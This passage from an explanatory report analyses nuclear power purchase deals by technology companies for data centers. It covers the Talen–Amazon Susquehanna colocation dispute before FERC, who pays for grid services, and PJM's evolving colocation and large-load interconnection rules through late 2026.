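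Days earlier, Amazon had signed a 20-year contract that supports 190 MW of uprates and a longer operating life at Constellation's Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Together, the uprates in the two deals come to almost 1.1 GW (Walton 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). Google has also agreed to support about 96 MW of uprates at Georgia Power's share of the Vogtle and Hatch plants. In Finland, it has signed for up to half the capacity of the Loviisa plant.

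Meta has signed for more existing output than Google. Its 20-year contract for Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois, which begins in June 2027, covers 1,121 MW, apparently including a 30 MW uprate. Meta has a larger contract with Vistra, another merchant generator. *Vistra Signs 20-Year PPA for 2,609 MW Nuclear Supply to Meta Operations*, an item for investors, lists 2,176 MW from the existing Perry and Davis-Besse plants in Ohio and 433 MW from uprates there and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Deliveries start in late 2026 and increase until 2034.

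Technology companies also compete with ordinary businesses for nuclear power. Walmart will buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois under two 15-year terms, the first starting in 2029. The purchase includes energy, capacity and environmental attributes, and 30 MW of it comes from an uprate (Constellation, 2026).

Oracle has committed to subscribe to part of the electricity from Point Beach, an existing NextEra plant in Wisconsin, if state regulators approve. Oracle presents the deal as relief for local utility customers, because it would absorb about $300 million of the plant's rising costs.

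New reactors are much further off. KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy* reports that Amazon is part of a $500 million deal aimed at 5 GW of new nuclear projects by 2039. Meta is looking for sites for new reactors, and Google and NextEra have agreed to explore building some. The NRC has now approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a type meant to be quicker to build, at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site. According to the NRC (2026), the review took 14 months, and construction has not begun.

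The table breaks down the megawatts each buyer has signed for. It leaves out Amazon's contract with Talen, which also draws on an existing plant.

| Buyer and plant | Existing output | Uprates | Restarts | New reactors | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Crane | – | – | 835 | – | 20 years |
| Google, Duane Arnold | – | – | 615 | Agreement with owner to explore | 25 years |
| Google, Constellation plants in PJM | 2,700 | 890 | – | – | 15 years for existing output, 20 for uprates |
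| Google, Vogtle and Hatch | – | 96 | – | – | Unclear |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | Unclear | 190 | – | – | 20 years |
| Amazon, planned reactors | – | – | – | 5,000 by 2039 | – |
| Meta, Clinton | About 1,091 | 30 | – | – | 20 years |
| Meta, Vistra plants | 2,176 | 433 | – | – | 20 years |
| Oracle, Point Beach | Part of the plant | – | – | – | Unclear |
| Walmart, Dresden | About 146 | 30 | – | – | Two 15-year terms |
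| Cooperatives, Palisades | – | – | About 800 | – | Unclear |

Excluding planned reactors, the technology companies' deals of known size total about 9,050 MW. Almost 6,000 MW of that, or two-thirds, is power that plants already produce. Uprates account for about 1,640 MW and restarts for 1,450 MW.

### Whether the deals take power from others

Critics argue that when a data center buys the existing output of a plant that used to supply homes and factories, other customers have to find replacement power in a tight market. Sellers reply that long contracts keep plants open and pay for upgrades that benefit the whole grid.

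Critics and sellers disagree partly because critics compare a deal with a world that has fewer data centers, while sellers compare it with one that has the same data centers and no deal. Suppose Google builds data centers that draw the full 3,590 MW in its Constellation deal. The uprates add 890 MW of supply, so the grid has 2,700 MW less to spare than it would have had without the data centers. If Google would have built them anyway and bought power on the open market, the grid would have had 3,590 MW less to spare without the deal, so the deal leaves it 890 MW better off.

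Which comparison is fairer depends on whether the contracts lead to more data centers or earlier ones. A company can run a data center without a long-term contract, but having one protects it from rising prices for 15 or 20 years, which makes it easier to commit tens of billions of dollars to hardware. Dominguez defended Constellation's sales with a similar argument in Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). He called existing plants the "bedrock" of the early data economy because the industry would otherwise have to wait for new plants before connecting data centers. If he is right, contracts for existing output help demand grow faster than supply, which is what the critics fear.

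PJM has little spare capacity for that. In its auction for 2027/2028, it failed for the first time to buy enough capacity to meet its reliability standard, which allows a shortage on about one day in ten years.

#### Existing output

The claim that a contract keeps a plant open is strongest for Clinton. Illinois electricity customers had supported the plant through zero-emission credits, a subsidy due to expire in 2027, and KTVU reported that the plant was in danger of closing when it expired. Constellation (2025) said Meta's contract would support the plant's operation for another two decades after the credits ended. If Clinton would otherwise have closed, Meta preserved nearly 1,100 MW of supply and took over a cost that electricity customers had been paying.

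The risk of closure has probably fallen since Meta signed in June 2025, because other buyers now want the same kind of power. In the second quarter of 2026, Constellation signed contracts of 15 to 20 years for about 920 MW of nuclear power, of which about 890 MW was existing output. If Meta had withdrawn, another customer might have kept Clinton running.

That makes the claim harder to accept for Google's 2,700 MW. Constellation says the agreement gives it assured revenue and keeps existing plants viable. But it has not shown that any of them was about to close, and a company with many willing buyers is unlikely to shut profitable reactors. The agreement may still help pay for the 890 MW of uprates if Google is paying more than the market price for existing power, but the companies haven't published the prices.

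Contracts can also help a plant renew its license, but that adds supply only after the current license runs out. The licenses of the Vistra plants in Meta's contract expire between 2036 and 2047. Renewing them could matter a great deal in the 2040s, but it won't relieve a shortage in 2028.

Oracle's subscription at Point Beach doesn't add new supply either. Its benefit to other customers depends on the cost of replacing the power Oracle takes. If the local utility can buy replacement power for less than it would have paid for power from Point Beach, its customers gain. If the replacement costs more, they could lose some or all of the $300 million that Oracle says it will absorb. The state commission can check that calculation before it approves the deal.

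#### Uprates

Uprates fit the sellers' argument much better. A merchant generator has no captive customers to repay a $4.3 billion investment, but a 20-year contract gives it a reason to spend the money. The new megawatts go to the grid and would still be available if the buyer later closed its data centers.

The upgrades may be finished only after the demand arrives, though. Until then, a data center that opens in 2027 would draw on the plants' existing output. Google's upgrades will take until as late as 2032. Meta's deliveries from Vistra begin in late 2026, so much of the early supply will presumably be existing output too.

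Corio says the Google uprates come at no cost to other ratepayers. That is plausible for the cost of the upgrades, which Google's payments are meant to cover. But everyone's bills could still rise when new data centers raise the market price of energy and capacity.

Taxpayers may also share the risk. When the Google deal was announced, Dominguez described its benefits as "funded by private entities". Three weeks later, the Department of Energy conditionally offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). That is close to the combined size of the Google and Amazon uprates, so the loan would probably cover much of the same work. Constellation would have to repay it, but if a federal loan would have been enough to get the upgrades built without the technology companies' deals, those companies deserve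 less credit for the new supply.

#### Restarts

A restart most clearly adds supply, because a closed reactor produces nothing. In Energy Digital (2026), Bobby Hollis, then Microsoft's vice president of energy, described the Crane deal as bringing a significant supply of power back to PJM. As long as Microsoft's new data centers use no more than Crane produces, other customers have at least as much electricity as before.

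The net gain in capacity depends on the baseline. Crane would count for 803 MW, but up to 760 MW of the rights it needs come from Eddystone, so the gain could be as little as 43 MW compared with the years when Eddystone's two units still counted. However, Constellation had decided to retire those units before it announced the restart, so it is fairer to credit Crane with most of the 803 MW. The Eddystone units can also still run in an emergency for as long as the federal orders last.

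Palisades adds about as much supply as Crane, but its contracts aren't tied to new data centers, so it should leave more power for other customers.

#### What rivals lose

These plants all still deliver to the grid, so a competitor loses only the chance to sign for the same megawatts, and an uprate or restart leaves more power on the grid for it to buy. A hyperscaler would need a direct connection to the plant to keep a reactor's existing output from everyone else, and Amazon and Talen first tried to expand such a connection in Pennsylvania.

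## Connecting a data center directly to a power plant, and the 2024 federal refusal

Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, has two 1,260 MW reactors. In March 2024 Talen announced that it had sold a neighboring data center campus to Amazon for $650 million and would power it directly from the reactors at a fixed price. Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025) describes a 960 MW campus on 1,200 acres, where Amazon's minimum purchases would rise in steps of 120 MW over several years. At full size the campus would use 38% of the plant's 2,520 MW output.

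In this form of colocation, a data center sits beside a power plant and connects on the plant's side of the grid connection. Talen already had permission to supply 300 MW this way when PJM asked FERC in June 2024 to raise the limit to 480 MW. FERC refused that November. Talen and Amazon then signed a much larger contract that delivers the power through the grid.

### How the direct connection works

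Normally a power plant sends its output through a meter onto the grid, and a data center elsewhere draws power from the grid through its own meter. At Susquehanna the data center's lines join the plant's before the power reaches the plant's meter, so people in the industry call the site "behind the meter". PJM then deals with a slightly smaller power plant instead of a new customer.

The terms are in the plant's interconnection service agreement (ISA), the contract that governs its connection to the grid. FERC's staff approved an amended ISA for the first 300 MW in March 2023. The commissioners didn't vote on it because nobody had objected. Talen could connect up to 150 MW behind each reactor, but in return it had to give up some of the plant's capacity interconnection rights. According to FERC, by mid-2024 one reactor had lost 148 MW of these rights to the data center and 13 MW more because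 of its performance, leaving 1,099 MW. Each megawatt Talen set aside for the data center reduced the capacity it could sell to the grid by roughly one megawatt.

PJM explained that Talen would have to go through a new process to regain those rights, even if the data center wasn't using all the capacity the plant had withdrawn. If Talen had set aside 480 MW and the campus ran at half load for a year, the reactors could presumably still send the spare energy to the grid, but PJM couldn't count it as capacity. A direct connection can therefore keep part of an existing plant's capacity off the market even when the buyer doesn't need it.

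The Utah gas plant built for a data center stays off the grid, but a nuclear plant can't, because it needs outside electricity to operate and has to stay synchronized with the grid. If a reactor at Susquehanna shuts down suddenly, power can flow from the grid through the plant's equipment to the data center there. PPL Electric Utilities, which owns the local transmission lines, told FERC that a load it had never been able to see would then appear without notice.

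Talen's safeguard is an isolation breaker. When a reactor fails, duplicate signals open the breaker, which cuts the data center off from the grid.

The other reactor can then supply the data center, but Talen has already sold that reactor's capacity to the grid, so it can't simply divert the power. Under the terms PJM proposed in 2024, Talen could not install equipment to switch reactors automatically. It would have to ask PJM, which would first check whether the grid could spare the power. In some conditions, Talen would also have to buy replacement capacity. PJM would be most likely to refuse when power was scarce. Amazon would need its own generators or batteries for those times, even though its data center was next to one of the largest nuclear plants in the country.

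The safeguards in place before the 2024 proposal had already failed once. In November 2023, one of the reactors unexpectedly went out of service. The data center should have switched to the other reactor but instead drew power from the grid for several hours, which the 2023 agreement required Talen to prevent. Talen acknowledged the error in October 2024, ten days before FERC ruled, and said it had paid the transmission owner's charges and added equipment to prevent a recurrence.

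The wider grid also limits how much power a plant can supply directly. PJM studied Talen's plans and found that the data center could take up to 480 MW without a material effect on the transmission system. Above that, the change in power flows would keep some generators from delivering their full output, so the grid would need upgrades before the data center could reach 960 MW. Without them, Amazon could get only 19% of the plant's output through its private connection.

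### The dispute over who pays for the grid

Two companies that own utilities elsewhere in PJM's region, Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), protested the amended agreement. They objected mainly that the data center would rely on the grid without paying for it.

PJM's rules offered network and point-to-point transmission service. The amended ISA described the data center as "not Network Load", and nobody had arranged point-to-point service for it. Exelon and AEP argued that this created a new class of customer that paid no transmission charges. PJM replied that the phrase only stated a fact, since no transmission customer had listed the data center as part of its load. It said the agreement left open whether the data center or its supplier would have to buy transmission service.

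The figure that drew the most attention was $140 million a year. Good (2024) reported that Exelon and AEP expected the larger connection to cost other customers between $58 million and $140 million annually. Their experts got the top figure by applying PPL's LP-5 retail rate to a 480 MW data center running at 98% of full load:

480 MW × 98% × 8,760 hours = 4.12 million MWh a year

$140 million ÷ 4.12 million MWh = about $34 per MWh

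The low estimate is about $14 per MWh. The calculation included transmission, distribution, PPL's surcharges, some services that PPL pays for through PJM, and taxes. By comparison, Utility Dive reported that Talen's share of Susquehanna's output cost less than $24 per MWh to produce in 2024. If the top estimate was right, avoiding the grid charges would save the buyer more per MWh than Talen spent generating the power.

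Talen, through the subsidiary that owns the plant, replied that nobody would have to pay the $140 million, which was the amount PPL would collect if the data center became an ordinary customer on its distribution system. Talen argued that the figure was at most revenue PPL would not earn, because PPL had built nothing to deliver power to the campus and so had no costs to pass on to anyone else. PPL agreed that the estimate was overstated and called it a hypothetical charge to a hypothetical customer.

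The two sides were comparing the deal with different alternatives. Suppose a utility's lines cost $1 billion a year and its existing customers pay for all of them. A data center joins the grid, pays $140 million a year and requires $40 million a year of new equipment. The other customers now pay $900 million, so they save $100 million. If the data center connects directly to a plant instead, the other customers keep paying $1 billion, so their bills don't rise but they miss that saving.

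On this reasoning, Talen was right that the $140 million was not a cost moved onto other customers. But Exelon and AEP had identified a real loss if Amazon would otherwise have connected through the grid. When Amazon agreed to connect that way in 2025, PPL's president, Christine Martin, similarly said in Power Magazine that large customers on PPL's network pay significant transmission charges, which lowers that part of everyone's bill.

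The data center would also receive a true subsidy if it used grid services without paying for them. Exelon and AEP pointed to ancillary services, which keep the grid stable and help restart it after a blackout. A data center's demand goes up and down, while reactors normally run at a steady output, so other plants must make up the difference from moment to moment. Susquehanna also can't restart the grid by itself after a blackout. Constellation, which supported Talen, answered that protective equipment could isolate the data center completely. It said that if anyone used these services, it was the power plant, and that the data center would not increase the plant's use of them.

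PJM's own testimony weakened that argument. At a Maryland hearing in September 2024, PJM said colocated load is connected to the grid and synchronized with it whenever it consumes power, and therefore benefits from it. This is good evidence that the data center would use some grid services, but it doesn't establish what they are worth. Exelon and AEP never priced them separately, and the real subsidy could be much smaller than $140 million.

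Both sides had money at stake. Constellation accused its opponents of wanting to build more transmission, on which regulators let utilities earn a return. World Nuclear News' *Talen opposes objection to Susquehanna data centre plans* quoted Talen's argument that all the "impacted parties" supported the amendment and that Exelon and AEP were not impacted parties. But Talen's supporters included Constellation, Vistra and Calpine, which own power plants and could have used an approval to justify similar deals.

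### Extending the model to every nuclear plant

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, was more concerned about the precedent the deal would set than about the one campus. It said the main benefit to the data center was avoiding state and federal regulation and the associated charges. It also called full isolation from the grid an "illusion", because the plant and the data center would still depend on the grid for frequency control, reserves and other services.

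The monitor then considered what would happen if every nuclear plant in PJM did the same. Engineers built much of the grid to carry nuclear power to customers, so power flows would change significantly. Energy prices would rise because plants that cost more to run would replace the nuclear output. Capacity prices would rise too, because the nuclear plants would have less capacity to sell. Emissions would increase as plants that burn fuel ran more often.

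Talen's experts replied that the effect on energy prices should be the same however a data center connects. A 1,000 MW data center leaves the grid with 1,000 MW less to spare, whether it adds to demand by connecting to the grid or reduces supply by connecting behind the meter. Events in PJM support this argument. In June 2025, according to Utility Dive, the monitor linked a $9.3 billion increase in capacity market revenue to forecast growth in data centers, however they connected. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, wanted PJM to require new data centers to bring their own new power supplies.

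As with the other nuclear contracts, their argument is weaker if the deals let data centers open earlier. Talen itself defended colocation as a way for customers to seek the fastest and cheapest power supply.

Capacity is a bigger problem for the argument. A data center on the grid that needs less power than expected frees capacity for other customers, but capacity that a plant has given up for a direct connection stays off the market until the plant regains its rights. A company with direct connections to many nuclear plants could therefore keep a lot of capacity from its rivals while using only part of it. It would have to pay for any minimums it had agreed to, and PJM could require grid upgrades before the connection at each plant grew. At Susquehanna, going beyond the first 480 MW would have required such upgrades.

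### What FERC decided

Since 2003 FERC has required grid operators to use a standard ISA for large power plants, partly to keep them from favoring some generators over others. A grid operator that wants different terms for one plant must show they are necessary because of "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors". In August 2024 FERC's staff asked PJM to explain why each of its unusual terms met that test. PJM answered that no one had connected a large data center to an existing nuclear plant in this way before, and that FERC could limit its approval to this case.

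On November 1, 2024, FERC ruled two to one that PJM had not shown that the nonstandard terms were necessary. Many of them matched guidance that PJM had published in April for colocation anywhere in its region, after almost two years of talks with its members failed to produce formal rules. FERC reasoned that if PJM meant to offer the same terms to other plants, it could hardly argue that Susquehanna's circumstances required them. PJM's filing had also mentioned other companies that wanted to add data centers behind the meter.

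FERC acknowledged that the filing left "multiple important questions unresolved" and declined to answer them. It did not decide whether the data center should pay for transmission, whether the $140 million estimate was right, or whether a 480 MW connection would be reliable.

Press accounts often misstate why FERC rejected the agreement. Power Magazine's *FERC Blocks PJM Proposal to Expand Amazon Data Center Load*, for example, reported that FERC had rejected it "citing grid reliability and cost fairness concerns". Opponents of the deal had raised those concerns, but FERC did not rule on them. A finding that colocation was unfair or unsafe would have put most such deals in doubt. But PJM lost for lack of proof, so another applicant could try again with terms that really were specific to its plant.

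The ruling also left the 300 MW connection in place under its old terms. PPL had supported the amendment because it set out more clearly what would happen if a reactor failed while the data center kept running. PPL told FERC that a rejection would leave it and PJM in an untenable position on reliability. The decision's immediate effect was therefore to block stronger safeguards for the existing load, although many people read it as a victory for reliability.

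Only three of the five commissioners took part. Mark Christie and Lindsay See formed the majority, and the chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented.

Christie also wrote a concurrence, which may have caused some of the confusion about the ruling. He quoted the market monitor's warnings at length, said that colocation could have "huge ramifications" for reliability and consumers' costs, and warned that other companies would use an approval as a precedent. But he said he had an open mind, and that the Susquehanna arrangement might be lawful if PJM could prove its case. The rejection was without prejudice, so PJM could file again.

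Phillips called the decision a step backward for reliability and national security. He thought the exception for unusual agreements was meant for first-of-its-kind projects like this one. He would have approved the 480 MW and required PJM to report regularly on how the arrangement worked, including the use of backup power. FERC could have changed the terms later, as the agreement expressly allowed.

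Phillips's best argument was about the safeguards, because PPL, which had to manage the risk, wanted them. He had less support for his national security argument that the United States needs data centers to keep its lead in AI and that FERC was obstructing them. The majority replied that he had given no details of how the order would harm national security. Seven months later, Amazon arranged to buy far more of Susquehanna's power through the grid, which suggests the obstacle was smaller than he feared.

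PJM did not pursue the amendment further, but Talen asked FERC to reconsider. On April 10, 2025, FERC refused, again by two votes to one. According to a note on LexBlog, FERC clarified that its decision did not prevent others from filing nonstandard agreements for colocated data centers. Phillips dissented again. In a short FERC statement, he said he hoped that FERC's separate review of PJM's colocation rules, opened that February, would remove what he saw as unnecessary roadblocks.

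Talen had already appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in January. Bloomberg Tax's *FERC Arbitrarily Rejected Amazon Nuclear Energy Deal, Court Told* (2025) reported Talen's argument that FERC had misapplied its own test. In its October *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), FERC first asked the court to dismiss the case because Talen had since agreed to give up the direct connection, and then defended the ruling. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

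### The larger contract that followed

Talen and Amazon announced their new agreement on June 11, 2025. Talen will supply up to 1,920 MW through 2042, and PPL will deliver it over the grid. The agreement didn't need FERC's approval because it is an ordinary retail sale and doesn't change the plant's ISA. Amazon also gave up an option to limit its campus and purchases to 480 MW. Talen agreed to end a lease, tied to a bitcoin mining operation at the plant, that had committed some of the nuclear power at below-market prices.

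| Arrangement | Maximum supply | Share of plant | Connection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 agreement | 300 MW | 12% | Direct | FERC staff approved it |
| 2024 amendment | 480 MW | 19% | Direct | FERC rejected it |
| Full campus plan | 960 MW | 38% | Direct | Needed grid upgrades |
| 2025 contract | 1,920 MW | 76% | Through the grid | Needed no FERC approval |

FERC's refusal changed how Amazon would receive the power and what it would pay for delivery, but it did not stop the purchase. Amazon ended up with twice as much power as it had planned for the campus, equal to about 85% of Talen's 90% share of the plant's output. A cooperative owns the other 10%.

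The contract doesn't commit Talen to adding new supply, although the companies agreed to study uprates and small modular reactors. Including the full 1,920 MW, the technology companies' nuclear deals of known size total about 11,000 MW, of which 72% is existing output.

Talen expects about $18 billion in revenue over the life of the contract. Dividing that by the most electricity Amazon could take in 17 years gives a minimum average price:

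1,920 MW × 8,760 hours × 17 years = 286 million MWh

$18 billion ÷ 286 million MWh = about $63 per MWh

The real average must be higher, because Amazon won't take the full amount at first. Talen plans to deliver between 840 and 1,200 MW in 2029 and between 1,680 and 1,920 MW in 2032. If deliveries start at 300 MW and rise steadily to the top of each range, Amazon will receive about 240 million MWh, at an average of $75 per MWh. Once Amazon takes the full 1,920 MW, Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year, or about $83 per MWh, including the 2% annual increases that begin in 2028. Both prices are below the roughly $100 per MWh that Microsoft will reportedly pay for power from the restarted Crane reactor, but more than three times what the power cost Talen to produce in 2024.

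Amazon will also pay the transmission and distribution charges that it would have avoided with a direct connection. Scaled from 480 MW to 1,920 MW, Exelon and AEP's top estimate would put these charges at up to $560 million a year. The actual charges could be much lower, because they depend on how each data center connects and how much power it uses when demand peaks. But even $560 million would be less than 4% of the value that the hardware in 1,920 MW of data centers would lose each year, by the Foxconn chairman's figures.

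In return for those charges, Amazon can use the power at its other Pennsylvania sites, and it no longer has to ask PJM for access to the other reactor if one fails. Talen's chief executive, Mac McFarland, has said the company could repeat the model at its other plants, which would let Talen sell more power to data centers without asking FERC to approve each connection.

Amazon has less physical control than it would with a direct connection, and rivals lose only the chance to sign for the same megawatts, as with the other nuclear contracts that deliver through the grid. The contract could last beyond 2042, since the American Nuclear Society's *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania* mentions options to extend it. The reactors' current licenses expire in 2042 and 2044, so a long extension would require renewing them.

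Talen planned to move the existing 300 MW onto the grid in spring 2026, during a refueling outage and after changes to the transmission system. It is unclear whether that work was finished on time. In *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (November 2026), Talen Energy still counted the Amazon contract toward its long-term earnings. This shows that the sale was still in force, but not how the campus was getting its power.

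When Talen announced the 2025 contract, McFarland said the company would keep looking for regulatory and legal ways to preserve direct connections. Any new direct connection in PJM will probably come under general rules for colocation, which FERC told PJM to revise in June 2026 (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*).

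## Getting a grid connection under the newer rules

A hyperscaler can contract to buy a power plant's whole output and then wait years for the grid connection it needs to use the power. Even if a data center is beside the plant, its operator will usually want some backup from the grid.

Waiting for a grid connection can cost far more than the electricity. At $80 per MWh, a 500 MW data center running around the clock would pay about $350 million a year for power. If its owner had already bought the hardware, a year's delay would waste nearly $4 billion of the hardware's value, by the Foxconn chairman's figures. In PJM, the connection studies alone take about two years. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that PJM will add 2 to 3 GW of supply a year while data centers add 5 to 7 GW of demand.

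The rules that decide who connects first have changed several times since December 2025, and many of the changes are still only proposals.

### What FERC found wrong with PJM's rules

After FERC's 2024 refusal at Susquehanna, PJM still had no general rules for colocation. On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's existing terms unjust and unreasonable because plant owners couldn't tell what steps they had to take to serve a data center directly, and the utilities that own the lines handled similar projects differently.

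FERC also settled part of the argument between Talen and its opponents. It found that any data center synchronized with the grid benefits from regulation (balancing supply and demand from moment to moment) and black start (restarting the grid after a blackout). The data center's transmission customer must therefore pay for both services based on the site's full demand, even if the site never draws power from the grid.

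Netting was another problem. PJM let network customers subtract the output of on-site generators from their demand, without limit, before it calculated their transmission charges. A 500 MW site with a 450 MW generator could pay for 50 MW and still draw all 500 MW from the grid if the generator failed. PJM told FERC it had designed the rule for much smaller customers, such as a warehouse with solar panels.

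In June 2026 FERC accepted a 50 MW limit on how much on-site generation a customer can subtract from its demand at one location. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), a summary by the law firm Blank Rome, says that on-site generators with contracts in place on December 18, 2025 can keep the old treatment until those contracts end, including any renewals the contracts already allowed. Companies that signed early will therefore pay less than later arrivals, possibly for many years.

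The December order also requires a plant owner to name a transmission customer for the data center. The owner of an existing plant must pay for any grid upgrades needed to protect other customers, and the plant can't start serving the data center until the upgrades are finished. An owner can avoid naming a customer by disconnecting the plant from the grid entirely, but a nuclear plant can't run that way.

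### Three new ways to use the grid

Before the order, the main option was network service, which gives a customer the right to draw all the power it needs at any time. FERC told PJM to keep that option and add three others for colocated data centers that can limit what they take from the grid. In June, FERC extended the new options to other customers with on-site generation.

Interim non-firm service is for a data center that wants full network service but can't wait for the transmission upgrades. PJM supplies what the existing grid can carry and may interrupt service when the grid can't meet demand. Once the upgrades are complete, the data center moves to network service automatically. Until then, its transmission customer pays the full network rate for transmission but nothing for capacity, because PJM doesn't buy capacity for the data center.

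With firm contract demand, the customer reserves a fixed number of megawatts and pays for transmission and capacity on that amount, whether or not it uses the power. PJM treats the reserved amount like other firm service but has no duty to supply anything above it. This would suit a data center that generates most of its power on-site and needs a guaranteed supply for the rest.

Non-firm contract demand is for a data center that can run on its own supply and wants extra power from time to time. The customer can reserve it for an hour to a month, for example while the on-site plant is down for maintenance. PJM wanted to offer this service only during such outages, but FERC required it to be available every day, whenever the lines have capacity that firm customers don't need. A customer can also combine it with firm contract demand.

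| Service | Pays for transmission on | Pays for capacity on | When PJM can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | Full demand | Full demand | Along with other firm customers |
| Interim non-firm | Full network rate | Nothing | Before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | Reserved amount | Reserved amount | Along with other firm customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | Reserved amount, at a lower rate | Nothing | Before firm customers |

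A data center can reserve zero megawatts of non-firm service and pay no transmission charge. This is close to what Talen wanted in 2024, except that the customer must pay for regulation and black start. FERC considered adding a charge for being attached to the grid but decided it didn't have enough evidence to justify one. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026), Commissioner Judy Chang agreed to wait but warned that these data centers could shift costs onto other customers if they pay little toward the lines.

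FERC also wanted to stop customers from buying firm service only in years when capacity is scarce. PJM buys capacity about three years ahead, so a customer that quit suddenly would leave others paying for its share. A customer with firm contract demand can't switch to the non-firm version for five years and must give 42 months' notice to end the service.

Each site on the new services needs equipment that keeps it from drawing more than it has reserved. Under the new rules, a customer whose site drew too much, as Susquehanna's did in 2023, would owe a financial penalty. If the control equipment malfunctioned, PJM would suspend the service for up to 120 days, and end the agreement after a second malfunction.

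### Paying for 50 MW or for 500 MW

A 500 MW data center with a 450 MW plant on-site could take network service for the full 500 MW or reserve 50 MW of firm contract demand. Wilson and colleagues give PJM's capacity price for 2025/2026 as $269.92 per megawatt-day, or about $98,500 per megawatt for the year. Transmission rates vary by zone, so this example uses an assumed rate of $50,000 per megawatt. It leaves out reserve requirements and the 50 MW that some network customers could still subtract.

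| Yearly cost | Network service, 500 MW | Firm contract demand, 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | $49.3 million | $4.9 million |
| Transmission | $25.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $74.3 million | $7.4 million |
| Firm grid supply if the on-site plant fails | 500 MW | 50 MW |

Regulation and black start would cost the same either way, because both are based on the full 500 MW.

The smaller reservation probably saves much less than the roughly $67 million a year it appears to. With network service, the on-site plant could presumably sell its 450 MW of capacity to the grid for up to $44 million. With a 50 MW reservation, it would have to keep that capacity for the data center. Losing those sales could reduce the saving to about $22 million, nearly all of it from transmission.

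In return, the data center has to shut down 450 MW of computers almost immediately if the on-site plant fails, unless it has batteries or backup generators. By the Foxconn chairman's figures, the idle hardware would lose nearly $10 million of value a day, so a little over two days of outages would use up a $22 million saving. A plant available 99.9% of the time, like the one Williams designed in Utah, would be down for much less time than that. A reactor that shuts for weeks to refuel would also need non-firm service, which PJM could refuse if the lines were full.

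The better reason to reserve 50 MW is that the data center could open sooner. PJM only has to plan the grid for the reserved amount, so the site may need fewer new lines. If that let a 500 MW site open a year earlier, it would avoid nearly $4 billion of depreciation on idle hardware, far more than either bill. But FERC requires PJM to study requests for firm contract demand in the same group process as network service, so the customer can't skip the study queue.

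### From the June orders to the November filings

The December order covered colocation in PJM. The federal government also wanted faster connections for data centers that get their electricity through the grid in the ordinary way. In October 2025 the Department of Energy proposed national rules under a rarely used legal authority and asked FERC to act on them.

FERC instead addressed each region separately. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six grid operators to justify or change their rules, after finding preliminarily that those rules appeared to be unlawful. The orders didn't change any tariff (an operator's official rates and terms) or prescribe particular rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. White & Case, another law firm, notes that FERC left open the possibility of rules for areas without a regional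 operator.

Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to deal with the problems it had identified (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). Consumer advocates from five states argued that FERC's order to PJM failed to address who should pay for the network upgrades that data centers require (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

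PJM had also drawn up its own plan for large loads. Its "bring your own new capacity" rule would have let PJM cut off a large load that hadn't brought matching new generation. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, including that rule and a proposed interim service. According to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026), FERC's reasons were that the plan for cutting off these customers intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory.

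The rule would have changed the value of the nuclear contracts. Most of the nuclear power that technology companies have contracted for is existing output, which presumably wouldn't have counted as new capacity. A company with uprates or a restarted reactor might have kept its data centers running while one that had bought existing output lost power. The rule would have discouraged companies from buying existing power, but it would also have favored those rich enough to finance new plants. A start-up that rented space and bought power from a retail supplier would have had little new capacity to offer.

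PJM filed a new proposal called Fast Energization on November 16. PJM would study new power plants and new large loads in a single process and cut the projected time from two years to one. *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), on the operator's news site, PJM Inside Lines, describes a quick initial screening that would give applicants an early idea of their prospects. Applicants would then have to prove they were ready, and put up money, sooner than they do now. States would also see which transmission costs came from data centers, so that they could bill the data centers for them. PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

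The other grid operators filed their proposals within days of PJM, and some include bring-your-own-capacity rules despite the October decision (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC could still accept a version that treats customers more evenly or leaves more to the states.

John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, a trade group for companies that PJM's plan is meant to help, opposes the plan. He argued that a combined queue would slow both new power plants and new customers (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). Combining the studies removes duplicate work, but a problem with one group of power plants could also delay data centers that don't depend on them. If Miller is right, companies that already have a connection will gain a larger advantage over those that still need one.

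As of early December 2026, the rules stood as follows:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| PJM's existing network and point-to-point service | In force |
| Clearer procedures for connecting new plants that serve colocated data centers | FERC accepted most of PJM's changes in April 2026 |
| The three new services for colocated data centers | Required by FERC but not yet available |
| 50 MW limit on netting | FERC accepted the limit but sent back some details; existing users have a three-year transition |
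| PJM's October version of "bring your own new capacity" | Rejected |
| PJM's one-year joint study | Proposed |
| Other operators' November filings | Proposed |

The new services may not start until June 1, 2029, the date PJM proposed. In June, FERC asked PJM to justify that date and to consider whether the interim and non-firm services could begin earlier. A company planning a colocated data center for 2027 can't yet count on any of these services.

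### Queue places and duplicate requests

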